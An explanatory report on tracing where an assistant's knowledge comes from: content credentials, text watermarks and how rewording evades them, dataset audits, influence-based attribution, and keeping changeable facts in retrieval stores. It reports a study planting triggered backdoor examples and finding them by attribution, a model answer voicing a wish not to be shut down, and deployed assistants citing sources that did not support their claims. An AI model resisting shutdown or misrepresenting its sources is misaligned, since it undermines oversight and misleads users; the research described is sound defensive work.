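Credentials can fail simply because time has passed. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. These cases show that the flaws exist, but not how often people exploit them. Version 2.3 includes some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns.

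For continual training, the larger limitation is that most user messages are typed text. C2PA extended its standard to plain text documents in version 2.3. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts the signed history at the end of the text as invisible characters, so somebody who copies one sentence from the middle doesn't copy the history. Developers also can't treat missing credentials as suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that this would make sense only if honest content carried them.

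### How much existing datasets record

Developers often document whole training sets poorly. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 datasets that developers use to turn raw models into assistants, recording details including each dataset's sources, creators, licence, languages and topics. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the researchers' own search reduced this to 30%. Of the licences they checked on Hugging Face, a large public library of models and datasets, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the original author had chosen, often a more permissive one.

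The audit dated datasets by when they were published, which shows only the latest date the text could have been written. A recent dataset could therefore contain an outdated claim about a bridge, with nothing to show the claim's age.

A more recent audit suggests that documentation gets lost as data passes from one developer to another. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, could link only 26% of about 152,000 Hugging Face models to a training dataset, even counting datasets listed for a model's ancestors. They then checked whether developers passed on copyright notices, as common open licences require. They found that 28% of the models trained on datasets with the required documents kept the notice, as did 6% of the applications that used models with those documents.

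A developer that trains on its own users' messages has an advantage, because it can record each message when it arrives. The audits are more relevant to data that it buys or downloads. They also assess documentation for whole datasets, whereas tracing the bridge report requires a separate record of each message.

### Watermarks in machine-written text

Users often paste in text that an assistant wrote, which could put a model's own mistakes back into its training data. A watermark, a statistical pattern in machine-written text, could help a developer recognise such text. SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind, draws several candidate tokens from the model at each step, scores each one using a secret key and the preceding tokens, and tends to choose candidates with higher scores. A detector with the same key recalculates the scores for a passage and checks whether their average is unusually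 high.

Watermarks became widespread in 2026, when EU rules began to require providers to mark AI-generated content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company applies them worldwide and gives selected organisations access to a detector. OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October. The Indian Express's *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that ChatGPT will at first use it only in the EU, but developers elsewhere can turn it on.

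Watermark detection is far from reliable. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two models with 8 and 9 billion weights. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector recognised 39% of marked passages of 200 tokens and 56–59% of those of 400 tokens. On computer code it did little better than chance. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own detection figure for textGrain as about 80% at 200 tokens, with the same false-alarm target. Detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed, which suggests that a modest rewrite would hide most machine-written text.

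Even at the higher rate, the detector would be a crude filter. Suppose a million user messages are each 200 tokens long and a model wrote 1% of them. The detector would find about 8,000 of these but also flag about 9,900 messages written by people, so people would have written more than half of the flagged messages. If users had changed a quarter of the words in the machine-written messages, it would find only 1,700 of them.

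A watermark is especially hard to detect in a claim about a bridge. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that short passages give the detector little evidence, and that factual text leaves the model few free choices in which to place the pattern. Each company's key also detects only its own watermark, so Anthropic would not recognise a pasted answer from ChatGPT. A translation by Claude, however, carries a full watermark because Claude chooses every word. A filter against machine-written text could therefore discard good evidence, such as a witness's own account of the closed bridge that she had Claude translate.

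### Broken links and repeated sources

Provenance records can't trace a text past a paraphrase made outside the developer's systems. In the bridge example, the developer's software recorded which message the training example came from. A user who rewords a neighbour's post leaves no such record, and comparing hashes won't reveal the connection because the two texts have unrelated hashes.

Synthetic data, text that a model generates for training, can make a complete record of sources hard to use. If each synthetic text draws on ten earlier texts, then after three rounds of generation one example can derive from 1,000 original texts. A false report among them may have had no effect on the example, so removing everything derived from the report could discard a lot of sound data.

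A record can also make one source look like many. Suppose 300 people read the same mistaken post and tell the assistant that a bridge has closed. The record will contain 300 genuine accounts, and signatures would only confirm that 300 people wrote the messages. Counting each account once doesn't help, since each belongs to a different person.

The developer could have the assistant ask users how they know something and store the answer, but people may not remember, and coordinated accounts can all claim to have been there. Alternatively, the developer could group similar messages that arrive close together and count each group as one source. But that would also merge the reports of 300 drivers who each met the barrier and described it in much the same words. As with a sudden burst of ferry reports, the developer would need outside evidence to tell whether the messages came from one source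 or many.

### Privacy and the right to deletion

A record used to trace a false report to its source also shows what each person told the assistant and when. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection, because messages about a local bridge, a child's school and a clinic appointment may together identify the person who wrote them.

Watermarks could provide a second record of where a text came from. Anthropic says that its watermark contains no information about the user, and Nemecek and colleagues note that the published SynthID-Text method doesn't either. But a company that gave each customer a different key could identify which customer a text came from by checking which key matches, and no outside test could detect the use of separate keys. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding a user's identity in generated content so that investigators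 can trace harmful uses.

Deletion is harder still, because people in the EU can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data, and the company can't erase a name from a record that nobody can alter. One compromise is to keep only hashes in the permanent record, each computed from a message and a secret random number, and to store the messages, names and random numbers separately. When a user asks for deletion, the developer erases all three. Nobody can then use the remaining hash to check a guess about the text.

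Erasing the message also makes later repairs harder. If the bridge report proves false after its writer has had it deleted, a search of the records for the bridge may find nothing. The developer could keep a neutral label, such as "status of Harbour Bridge", with the number of the update. If only one person mentioned a subject, even the label might identify that person. Deleting the record does not change the model's weights.

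Pseudonymous credentials let people prove something about themselves without giving a name. An issuer, such as a bank or post office, checks a person's identity once and signs a credential. The person can then prove to the developer that she holds a valid one, and perhaps that she lives near the bridge. A well-designed system gives her the same pseudonym each time she uses one service and a different one elsewhere, so companies can't easily combine their records. But her messages to one company still form a profile, and if only a dozen people live near the bridge, that detail narrows the search to them. The developer also has to trust the issuer not to invent people.

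Proof of personhood aims to give every human exactly one credential, for example by checking official documents or scanning irises. An attacker who wanted 1,000 accounts would then need the credentials of 1,000 people, though some people would sell or rent theirs. Document checks exclude people without papers, and nobody can replace an iris scan after a leak. Even a perfect system would accept the same false claim from 300 people who had all read one mistaken post.

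## Tracing an answer back to its training data

Suppose an assistant tells a driver that Harbour Bridge has closed, and she asks where this information came from. The developer may find a training document that reports the closure. That document supports the answer but may not have caused it, because the model might have answered the same way without it. Other documents may have affected the answer without mentioning Harbour Bridge.

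Training-data attribution is the search for the training examples that caused a model's answer. A developer can look through the training data for the answer's wording, estimate how much each example changed the model, or train the model to name its sources. These methods all concern information stored in the model's weights, but an answer can also come from the context, as *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If the assistant had just retrieved a news page about the bridge, the developer should check that page first.

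### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that compares an answer with everything a model trained on. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose makers publish their training data. For the OLMo model with 32 billion weights, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and don't run past the end of a sentence. It keeps the stretches with the lowest product of token frequencies, which favors long stretches with rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps at most 23. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts the words a document shares with a query and gives rare words more weight.

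A sorted index makes this fast. It has an entry for every token in the training text, sorted in dictionary order by the text from that token onwards, so passages that begin with the same words are side by side. To find the longest match for part of an answer, the tool finds where that part would belong in the index and compares it with the two neighbouring entries. It finds the place by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps even with trillions of entries. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

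Liu and colleagues warn that the documents OLMoTrace lists are neither causes of an answer nor evidence for it. Shared wording can be accidental. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one match for an answer about the singer Celine Dion is "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from many performers' biographies. According to a judge model, only 63% of the documents that OLMoTrace listed first were relevant to the conversation. A relevant document may also contradict the answer. For example, the false claim "Harbour Bridge has closed" could match the sentence "It is not true that Harbour Bridge has closed".

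The search also misses training text that contributed to an answer but is worded differently. In preliminary tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) changed the names of variables and compared OLMoTrace with a rival method. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival, on a 100-point scale, at ranking the true source near the top. It did better than the rival on short passages, which often contain no changed name. Paraphrasing users' messages before training, as in the bridge example, would have much the same effect as changing the names.

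### Estimating influence

The influence of a training example on an answer is how much the answer's loss would change if the developer removed the example and retrained the model. If the loss is 0.9 with the example and 1.4 without it, the influence is 0.5, and the example made the answer about 1.6 times as likely. Measuring this directly for every example would require retraining the model once per example.

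Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied an older statistical method to modern machine learning to estimate the change without retraining. For a training set of N examples, the effect of removing example z on the loss of answer q is roughly

L_q(without z) − L_q(with z) ≈ (1/N) · ∇L_q(w) · H⁻¹ ∇L_z(w)

The two gradients measure how the model's fit to the answer and to the example changes with the weights. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. In directions where it curves sharply, removing one example barely changes the weights, because a larger change would raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by the inverse H⁻¹ therefore shrinks the contribution of those directions to the estimate.

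Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model. With 8 billion weights, H has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers replace it with much simpler matrices. The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, which language model training does not reach. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the result only as an estimate of how the model would respond if the example counted slightly more in training and the model stayed close to its present weights and outputs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) likewise interprets influence as sensitivity to an example, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

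Retraining a model without a single example is an unreliable way to measure that example's influence. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites work showing that the result depends heavily on chance differences between training runs. Researchers therefore often test influence estimates on large groups of examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 training runs of GPT-2, each on half of the data. It adds up the estimated influences within each half and checks whether the totals rank the runs in the same order as their actual losses. A method that does well on this test can still misjudge the influence of one user's message.

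Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) doubt that influence functions work for large language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they report consistently poor results in most of the settings they tested. They attribute these results to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty over whether training has converged, and the more basic problem that a change in the weights does not necessarily change the model's behavior.

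### Answers with many small causes

Grosse and colleagues made the first detailed study of influence in large models, using four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. For each question, they searched at least 10 million training sequences, a small part of the training data. In the 22-billion-weight model, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for 12–52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. But even in the largest model, single sequences rarely had an influence above 0.1. An influence of 0.1 means that one more copy of the sequence in the training data would make the whole answer about a tenth more likely. They concluded that the answers they examined came from many examples together.

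The most influential texts became harder to recognise as models grew. In one answer, an assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences shared a few words with this answer but were unrelated to its subject. For the largest, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a search for the answer's wording would probably have missed it.

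Word order also mattered. A training sequence had a clear influence only if words related to the question came before words related to the answer. If this holds for newer models, a report that "the crossing police have closed is Harbour Bridge" would have little influence on the answer to a question that starts with the bridge's name, even though the report contains that answer.

These results describe models before the training that turns them into assistants. They help explain how a model became able to give an answer, but not why the finished assistant gave that answer rather than another.

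### Support and cause compared

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) directly tested the difference between passages that support a model's answer and passages that cause it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages, about 160 billion tokens, and traced 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college lies. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with each of three methods: BM25; Gecko, which searches by meaning; and TrackStar, their own influence method. TrackStar compares gradients after corrections that keep long or unusual passages from dominating the results.

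To measure support, another model checked whether any of the ten passages stated the fact. Influence was measured as the change in the probability of the correct answer after the finished model was trained for one more step on a single retrieved passage.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average gain in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
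| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found affected the model more than twice as much as BM25's. In a second test, limited to 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, sentences known to state the fact raised the fact's probability by 0.52 points, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

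The influence measure somewhat favours TrackStar, because TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients at the final checkpoint and the test takes a step along such a gradient. The results show which passages would change the finished model, which is not quite the same as which passages shaped it during training. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, a further step on that passage may change the model little, so a small gain does not prove that the passage was unimportant.

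Many passages influenced the model's answers by shifting its guesses. When asked where the runner Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The highest-ranked passage was about an American professor whose first name is also Alemayehu, so the model had probably guessed the city from the name. For facts mentioned in 100 to 1,000 training passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's results stated the fact, and about as many only partly matched one of the names in it.

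TrackStar found sources less often for wrong answers than for correct ones. Of the 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, it found a passage supporting the model's answer for 28.5%, and many of those answers were acceptable, such as "actor" for a man listed as a comedian. The method also misses about half of the supporting passages for correct answers, so it cannot show that a false answer has no source. Still, if a driver asks who told the assistant that the bridge had closed, the assistant may have guessed.

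Chang and colleagues also showed that small tests can be misleading. *TRAK* (2023) had reported results on fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a fact. When Chang and colleagues repeated its method with 300 irrelevant sentences per fact, it scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means that a supporting sentence always came first. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, it scored 0.001. More encouragingly, as models grew and trained on more text, the sentences that most influenced them were more likely to support the fact.

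### Naming sources from memory

A developer can instead train a model to cite the documents it learned from. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models on titled documents, then taught them to cite the titles in their answers. The models had no access to the documents while answering, and the software let them cite only titles that existed.

Putting the title at the end of each document achieved little. In a more thorough version, a language model wrote two kinds of practice questions. Some named a title and asked for facts from that document, and others combined several documents and required their titles in the answer. The table gives the share of citations that were correct. A citation counted as correct if the cited document supported the claim or, in the last two rows, if it was the one the question was based on.

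| Documents | Title at the end, Qwen2.5-7B | With practice questions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

The comparison with GPT-4.1 is uneven because the researchers could not limit GPT-4.1 to valid titles. Even with the practice questions, about seven in ten citations were wrong. Accuracy reached 46.7% when the collection contained only the invented documents. It was still about 40% on questions where many wrong titles resembled the answer more than the right title did, so the model had learned more than how to guess from titles.

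The practice texts contained seven times as many tokens as the original documents, which would add a lot of training for a developer that updates a model every few hours. The method also needs a distinct title for each document, so Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates. Users' messages have no titles, and thousands of them may contain the same information.

A correct citation shows that the document supports the answer, but it is only weak evidence that the model learned the answer from that document. The model has learned to associate facts with titles, so it could cite a document for a fact it had already learned elsewhere. This is clearest for Wikipedia, where 20% of the model's citations were correct even when it had not been trained on the documents.

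### Adding up influence over updates

The influence formula describes a model with one training set and one set of final weights. Under continual training, a message about the ferry may enter one update, return in a later one through replay, and pull on different weights each time. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn that adds these effects together. Its practical version uses saved checkpoints:

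TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L_z(wᵢ) · ∇L_q(wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a checkpoint and ηᵢ is the learning rate, or step size, at that point. Each term is the earlier approximation of how one training step affects another question, with the sign reversed, so a positive score means the example made the answer more likely. For continual training, the sum should cover only the updates that used the example. The developer has to look up those updates in its provenance records.

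Take a model with just two weights, and a message that appears in two updates.

| Update | Learning rate | Message's gradient | Answer's gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 0.1 × (6 − 1) = 0.5 |
| Second | 0.1 | (1, 1) | (1, −3) | 0.1 × (1 − 3) = −0.2 |

The total of 0.3 means that the message lowered the answer's loss by about that much, making the answer about 1.35 times as likely. In the second update, after other training had changed the weights, the same message made the answer less likely. A developer that kept only the second checkpoint would get −0.2 and wrongly conclude that the message had made the answer less likely overall.

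Many developers would use only the final checkpoint, because using several is expensive. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers often do the same. In a test on handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that a checkpoint from the middle of training came closer to the full calculation than the final one did. By the end of training, the model has little left to learn, so the gradients are tiny.

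### How later updates hide or revive an effect

In its ideal form, TracIn follows every training step and scores each example by how much training on it reduced the answer's loss, so the scores of all the examples add up to the total reduction. But the scores measure each change when it happens and don't show how much of it remains after later training.

Suppose a message about the ferry lowers an answer's loss by 0.5, and later updates about other islands raise it by 0.6. The message still has a TracIn score of 0.5, although its effect on the answer has disappeared. Then a new message mentions the ferry in passing, and the loss drops by 0.6. TracIn credits the new message with the whole drop, even if it only restored what the model had learned from the first message. This is plausible because O'Neill and colleagues found that most of the gain in a fact's log-probability could remain after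 the model had stopped using the fact in its answers.

A model can also still reproduce old training text after a great deal of new training. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared a model before and after 30 billion tokens of further training, a third of them from the original collection. When prompted with the openings of documents in that collection, the earlier model copied at least 50 tokens in a row from the collection in 13.6% of its outputs, and the later model did so in 11.4%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model's current answers come from its most recent training.

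### What has to be stored

Chang and colleagues compressed the gradient of each of their 365 million passages to about 65,000 numbers. The compressed gradients for a single checkpoint still filled 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage. At that size per message, a developer that trained on a million messages every five hours would add roughly 420 terabytes of gradients a year.

The checkpoints also take up storage. At two bytes per weight, saving a checkpoint every five hours for a year takes 28 terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, and about 3.6 petabytes for one as large as Kimi K2.5. Tracing each answer then requires computing a new gradient for every checkpoint involved.

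*dattri-LLM* (2026), a library of attribution methods for large models, is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier software. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues adjust a model to make an answer more likely, and separately to make it less likely, and measure which training examples' losses change. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence. Their method needs no stored gradients, but the developer has to run the adjusted model on every candidate example for each answer it investigates.

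### Finding poisoned examples

Attribution can help clean up after an attack if somebody has noticed a bad answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 250 of 5,000 training examples so that a trigger in the prompt produced a planted response. It then used several attribution methods to rank the training examples for one such response. Gradient-based methods did consistently badly because the poisoned examples closely resembled the clean ones. RepT, a new method that uses the model's internal representations, ranked the poisoned examples almost perfectly at the top.

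*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) found that models were safer when retrained without the examples that attribution had identified as unsafe. On one test set, however, an ordinary classifier that used only the content of the examples detected unsafe ones better than attribution did.

Both studies tested unsafe or triggered behaviour, not false facts. The near-perfect result also comes from a set of only 5,000 candidates. The performance of TRAK's method dropped sharply on millions of sentences, which is a reason to wait for a larger test before relying on the near-perfect result.

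TracIn can also search for bad data before anyone has seen a bad answer, by measuring how much each training example affects its own loss. Examples that don't fit the rest score highly. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the images in a training set wrong labels, and more than 80% of these ranked in the top fifth. Coordinated false claims would be harder to find this way. Nine hundred messages with the same falsehood would lower one another's scores, while a single true report of an unexpected closure would score highly.

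### When thousands of users say the same thing

Removing one copy of a repeated claim barely changes the model's answer, even if the copies together decide it. Suppose an update contains 9,000 messages saying that Harbour Bridge has closed and 1,000 saying that it is open, and the model's probabilities match these shares, as in the example of Paris and Marseille. The model gives "closed" a probability of 90%. Without one of the 9,000 messages, it would give 89.999%. A perfect estimate of each message's effect would therefore be about 0.001 percentage points, and the 9,000 estimates would add up to about 9 points, but removing all 9,000 messages would lower the probability by 90 points.

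In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) attribute the error in estimating the effect of removing a large group of training examples to the usual formula's assumption that the weights barely change. Removing a large group can change them substantially. A correction for this gave better estimates in linear models, which are far simpler than language models.

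TracIn suits repeated claims better, because it measures what each copy did during training instead of what would happen without it. Its scores still depend on when the model saw each copy. If the first hundred messages teach the model that the bridge has closed, later ones change the model less and receive less credit, even if they come from the same campaign. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the version based on checkpoints gives identical examples the same score, which avoids favoring earlier copies but ignores the order in which the model saw them.

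*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested repetition by changing one property of the training text at a time, and found that both redundancy and distractors made attribution worse. It also notes that earlier comparisons conflict on whether gradient methods or BM25 work better, so developers have no established best method for ordinary cases either.

For an important claim, a developer could skip the estimates, repeat the update without any of the messages about the bridge, and compare the log-likelihood difference in the two versions of the model. The developer should train each version several times to separate the messages' effect from chance. If the messages were spread over 20 updates, all 20 would have to be repeated. The test would measure the claim's effect but could not show which of the 9,000 people started the claim.

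### What a developer can promise the user

A developer with good records can tell the driver whether the assistant had a document about the bridge in its context, and whether recent updates contained messages about it. The developer can also show her passages from the training data that state the claim, as long as it makes clear that these may not be the reason for the answer. OLMoTrace does something similar within seconds, and any company could offer this for a model whose training data it holds. Outsiders cannot check the result unless the data are public.

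When a model is trained on users' messages, the developer cannot always show the text behind an answer. Liu and colleagues warn that tracing can expose personal information in training data, and the matching passage could be another customer's private chat. The developer might then say only that 40 accounts had reported a closure on Monday. The driver could not tell from this whether those people had seen the barrier themselves.

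No current method justifies promising every user the source of an answer, because a well-known fact may have thousands of sources that each matter little, and a wrong answer may have none. A list of influential examples is more useful to the developer's staff, who can treat the examples as leads and test them by retraining.

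## Keeping changeable facts outside the weights

A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by keeping reports about bridges and ferries out of the weights. Such information can go into a store of documents or entries that people can read, date and correct. The assistant can then retrieve and cite the relevant entries when somebody asks.

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) gives the usual reasons for this design: facts in the weights are expensive to update and hard to trace. It follows the idea back to the 2020 systems REALM and RAG. RAG gave the approach its common name, retrieval-augmented generation. Atlas (2022) showed that a developer can update the store independently of the model.

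### From a question to a cited answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, describe a typical retrieval system. They cut Wikipedia articles about 2024 into passages of up to 1,000 tokens, with an overlap of 300 tokens so that a fact near a boundary stays in one piece. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a question q arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the system scores each passage d by

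s(q, d) = v(q) · v(d) / (|v(q)| |v(d)|)

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The 20 highest-scoring passages go to a slower model that reads the question and a passage together and ranks the passages again. The best four enter the context, with an instruction to answer only from them. In this test the model then picked one of several given answers. An assistant would write its own answer and link each claim to a passage, and a careful developer would add a check that the passage supports the claim.

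The score measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, not whether it is true or current. A town council's notices from 2018 and 2026 match "Who is the mayor?" equally well. If the search returns the wrong one, the model will quote it, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) warns. The store therefore needs to record which notice still applies.

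### An entry that keeps its history

Wikidata, a database of facts that volunteers edit, is a working example. A statement there can have qualifiers, such as start and end dates, and references to its sources. Each statement also has a rank. According to *Help:Ranking*, the rank is normal by default, and editors can change it to preferred or deprecated.

Suppose Holm succeeds Berg as mayor on 3 May 2026, and a post on a local forum had named Dahl the winner the day before. The store could hold these entries.

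| Mayor | In office | Source | Entered | Status | Wikidata rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg | 2018 to 3 May 2026 | Council notice, 2018 | 2018 | Superseded | Normal, with an end date |
| Holm | From 3 May 2026 | Council notice, 3 May | 3 May | Current | Preferred |
| Dahl | Never | Forum post, 2 May | 2 May | Wrong | Deprecated, with a reason |

The editor keeps Berg's entry and adds an end date, because it was true for eight years, but deprecates Dahl's because it was never true. Wikidata's standard reasons for deprecating a value include an election result that a court or authority has invalidated and a date of death for somebody who turns out to be alive. The false entry stays visible with its reason, so the next editor who finds the forum post can see that somebody has already checked it.

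By default, a query returns the preferred statements, or the normal ones if none are preferred, as a developer explains on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikidata's programmers discuss their work. A query for the current mayor therefore returns Holm, while a query for the mayor in 2020 can use the dates to find Berg.

Disputes fit this scheme less well. If Dahl claims to have won and a court has yet to rule, editors might give both claimants normal rank, since preferred rank is meant to reflect consensus. But with no preferred statement, the default query would return every normal one, including Berg's. According to another discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, this happens because normal rank covers both old values that were once valid and current minority views. One contributor suggested a separate rank for outdated values. An assistant's store could instead use explicit labels such as "superseded"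 and "disputed", so that an answer about the mayor could name both claimants and the pending case.

The labels and dates still depend on people's decisions. Google instructs partners who supply it with office-holders' dates to prefer government-backed sources, but also to avoid gaps between terms, even if that means overriding those sources in unusual cases. Some statements also lack references, including several on the Wikidata page that defines the property *head of state (P35)*.

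### Retrieval and training compared

Yang and colleagues tested three models with 7 billion parameters each on questions about events in 2024, after the models' training data ended. Each question required several pieces of information and had four answer choices, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | No new information | Retrieval | Training on the articles | Training on practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
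| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

Retrieval more than doubled accuracy, while training on the articles added only 4 to 7 points. With retrieval, a quarter to a third of the answers were still wrong, although every question came from an article in the store.

Training on practice questions gave the best results, but the test design gave it an advantage. Two language models wrote questions from the same short passages, and the researchers used one model's questions for training and the other's for testing. The trained models had already practised answering questions in the same format about the same passages. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can mix learning facts with learning the patterns of a task. A developer would also have to produce practice questions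 about each new event before every update.

Training on the articles may have worked poorly partly because their text was plain. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method that generates a large amount of varied text from a small collection of documents and then trains a model on it. This raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 39.5% to 56.2%, which is more than 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave. The trained model also did better with retrieval than the original model, so a developer can use both.

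The methods also differ in how quickly a developer can fix a mistake. If an editor corrects the mayor's entry, the answer changes as soon as the search index refreshes. A correction through training has to wait for the next update, which takes five hours even at Cursor's pace. The model may then give the right name but still rely on the old one in other tasks.

Finding out what caused an answer is easier as well. The developer can remove one document from the context, ask again and compute

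log p(answer | question, document) − log p(answer | question)

If the probability of "Holm" falls from 0.90 to 0.05 without the council's notice, the difference in natural log probability is 2.9, and the notice clearly mattered. If it falls only to 0.85, the difference is 0.06, and the model would have given the answer anyway. Running the same test on a training example requires repeating part of the training.

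Retrieval takes more computation per question than answering from the weights. Four passages of 1,000 tokens each add 4,000 tokens to every question, or 4 billion tokens a day at a million questions a day. This would be wasteful for the capital of France, which never changes and is already in the model's weights. But for a small town's mayor, whom a few people ask about each day, retrieval takes far less computation than retraining.

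### Combining facts, and the July abstract

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (O'Neill, July 2026), the first version of the Zorvathine study, concluded that when facts must be combined or survive later training, "the reliable channel is context rather than the weights". The abstract of the later version, by O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, omits that sentence.

The clearest support for keeping changeable facts outside the weights comes from 47 questions that each required two invented facts. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 32% correctly when it had learned both facts through training and 91% when both were in its prompt. The model could use most of the trained facts individually, but when asked to recall one, it stated the fact correctly only 34% of the time. Adding its own recall attempts to the prompt closed about a sixth of the gap between 32% and 91%.

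Further training also did less harm to the model's ability to use facts in context. As the model was trained on twenty facts, each taught through varied examples, its accuracy on new facts in the prompt fell from 83% to 74%, a smaller drop than on tests of general ability. As described earlier, forgotten facts became usable again when they were put back in the prompt, so what remained of them in the weights did not interfere.

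These results support a narrower claim than the abstract's sentence. The 47 questions had passed a screening that kept only those a model could mostly answer with both facts in its prompt, which favours the 91% figure. The difference of 58 points is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 35 to 77, because there were only 14 pairs of facts. More importantly, the researchers supplied the right facts themselves. A deployed system has to find them. If c is the chance that an entry is correct, r the chance that the search finds it and u the chance that the model uses the entries properly, a question that needs k entries gets a correct answer with probability

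(c · r)ᵏ · u

assuming that the errors are independent. With c = 0.98, r = 0.90 and u = 0.90, this is 79% for one entry and 70% for two.

Training can also damage a model's ability to use facts in its context. After training on twenty repeated statements, the model correctly answered just 8% of questions about new facts in its prompt. After training on only one unrelated repeated statement, it scored zero on questions that needed two facts, because it recited that statement in every answer. A developer who moves facts to a store but keeps training the weights carelessly on other user messages could therefore damage the assistant's ability to use the store. It is unknown whether large assistants are as fragile as this small model.

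### Citations that do not support the answer

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of how deployed assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists reviewed 2,709 answers and found a significant problem of some kind in 45%, a significant sourcing problem in 31%, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

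Sometimes the cited page did not contain the claim, and some links led to pages that had never existed. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that only create an impression of research. Perplexity cited a Georgian broadcaster as confirming that an event had not happened, when the broadcaster had simply not covered it. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 15–24% for the other three assistants. It often attributed a claim to a broadcaster without a link. The EBU suspects its own prompts contributed, because it had asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's material where possible.

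The assistants had the most trouble with changing facts. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants often combined articles from different dates, although retrieval is supposed to help most with questions like the one about the death toll. Copilot cited an article from 2006 to support a claim that a vaccine trial was under way.

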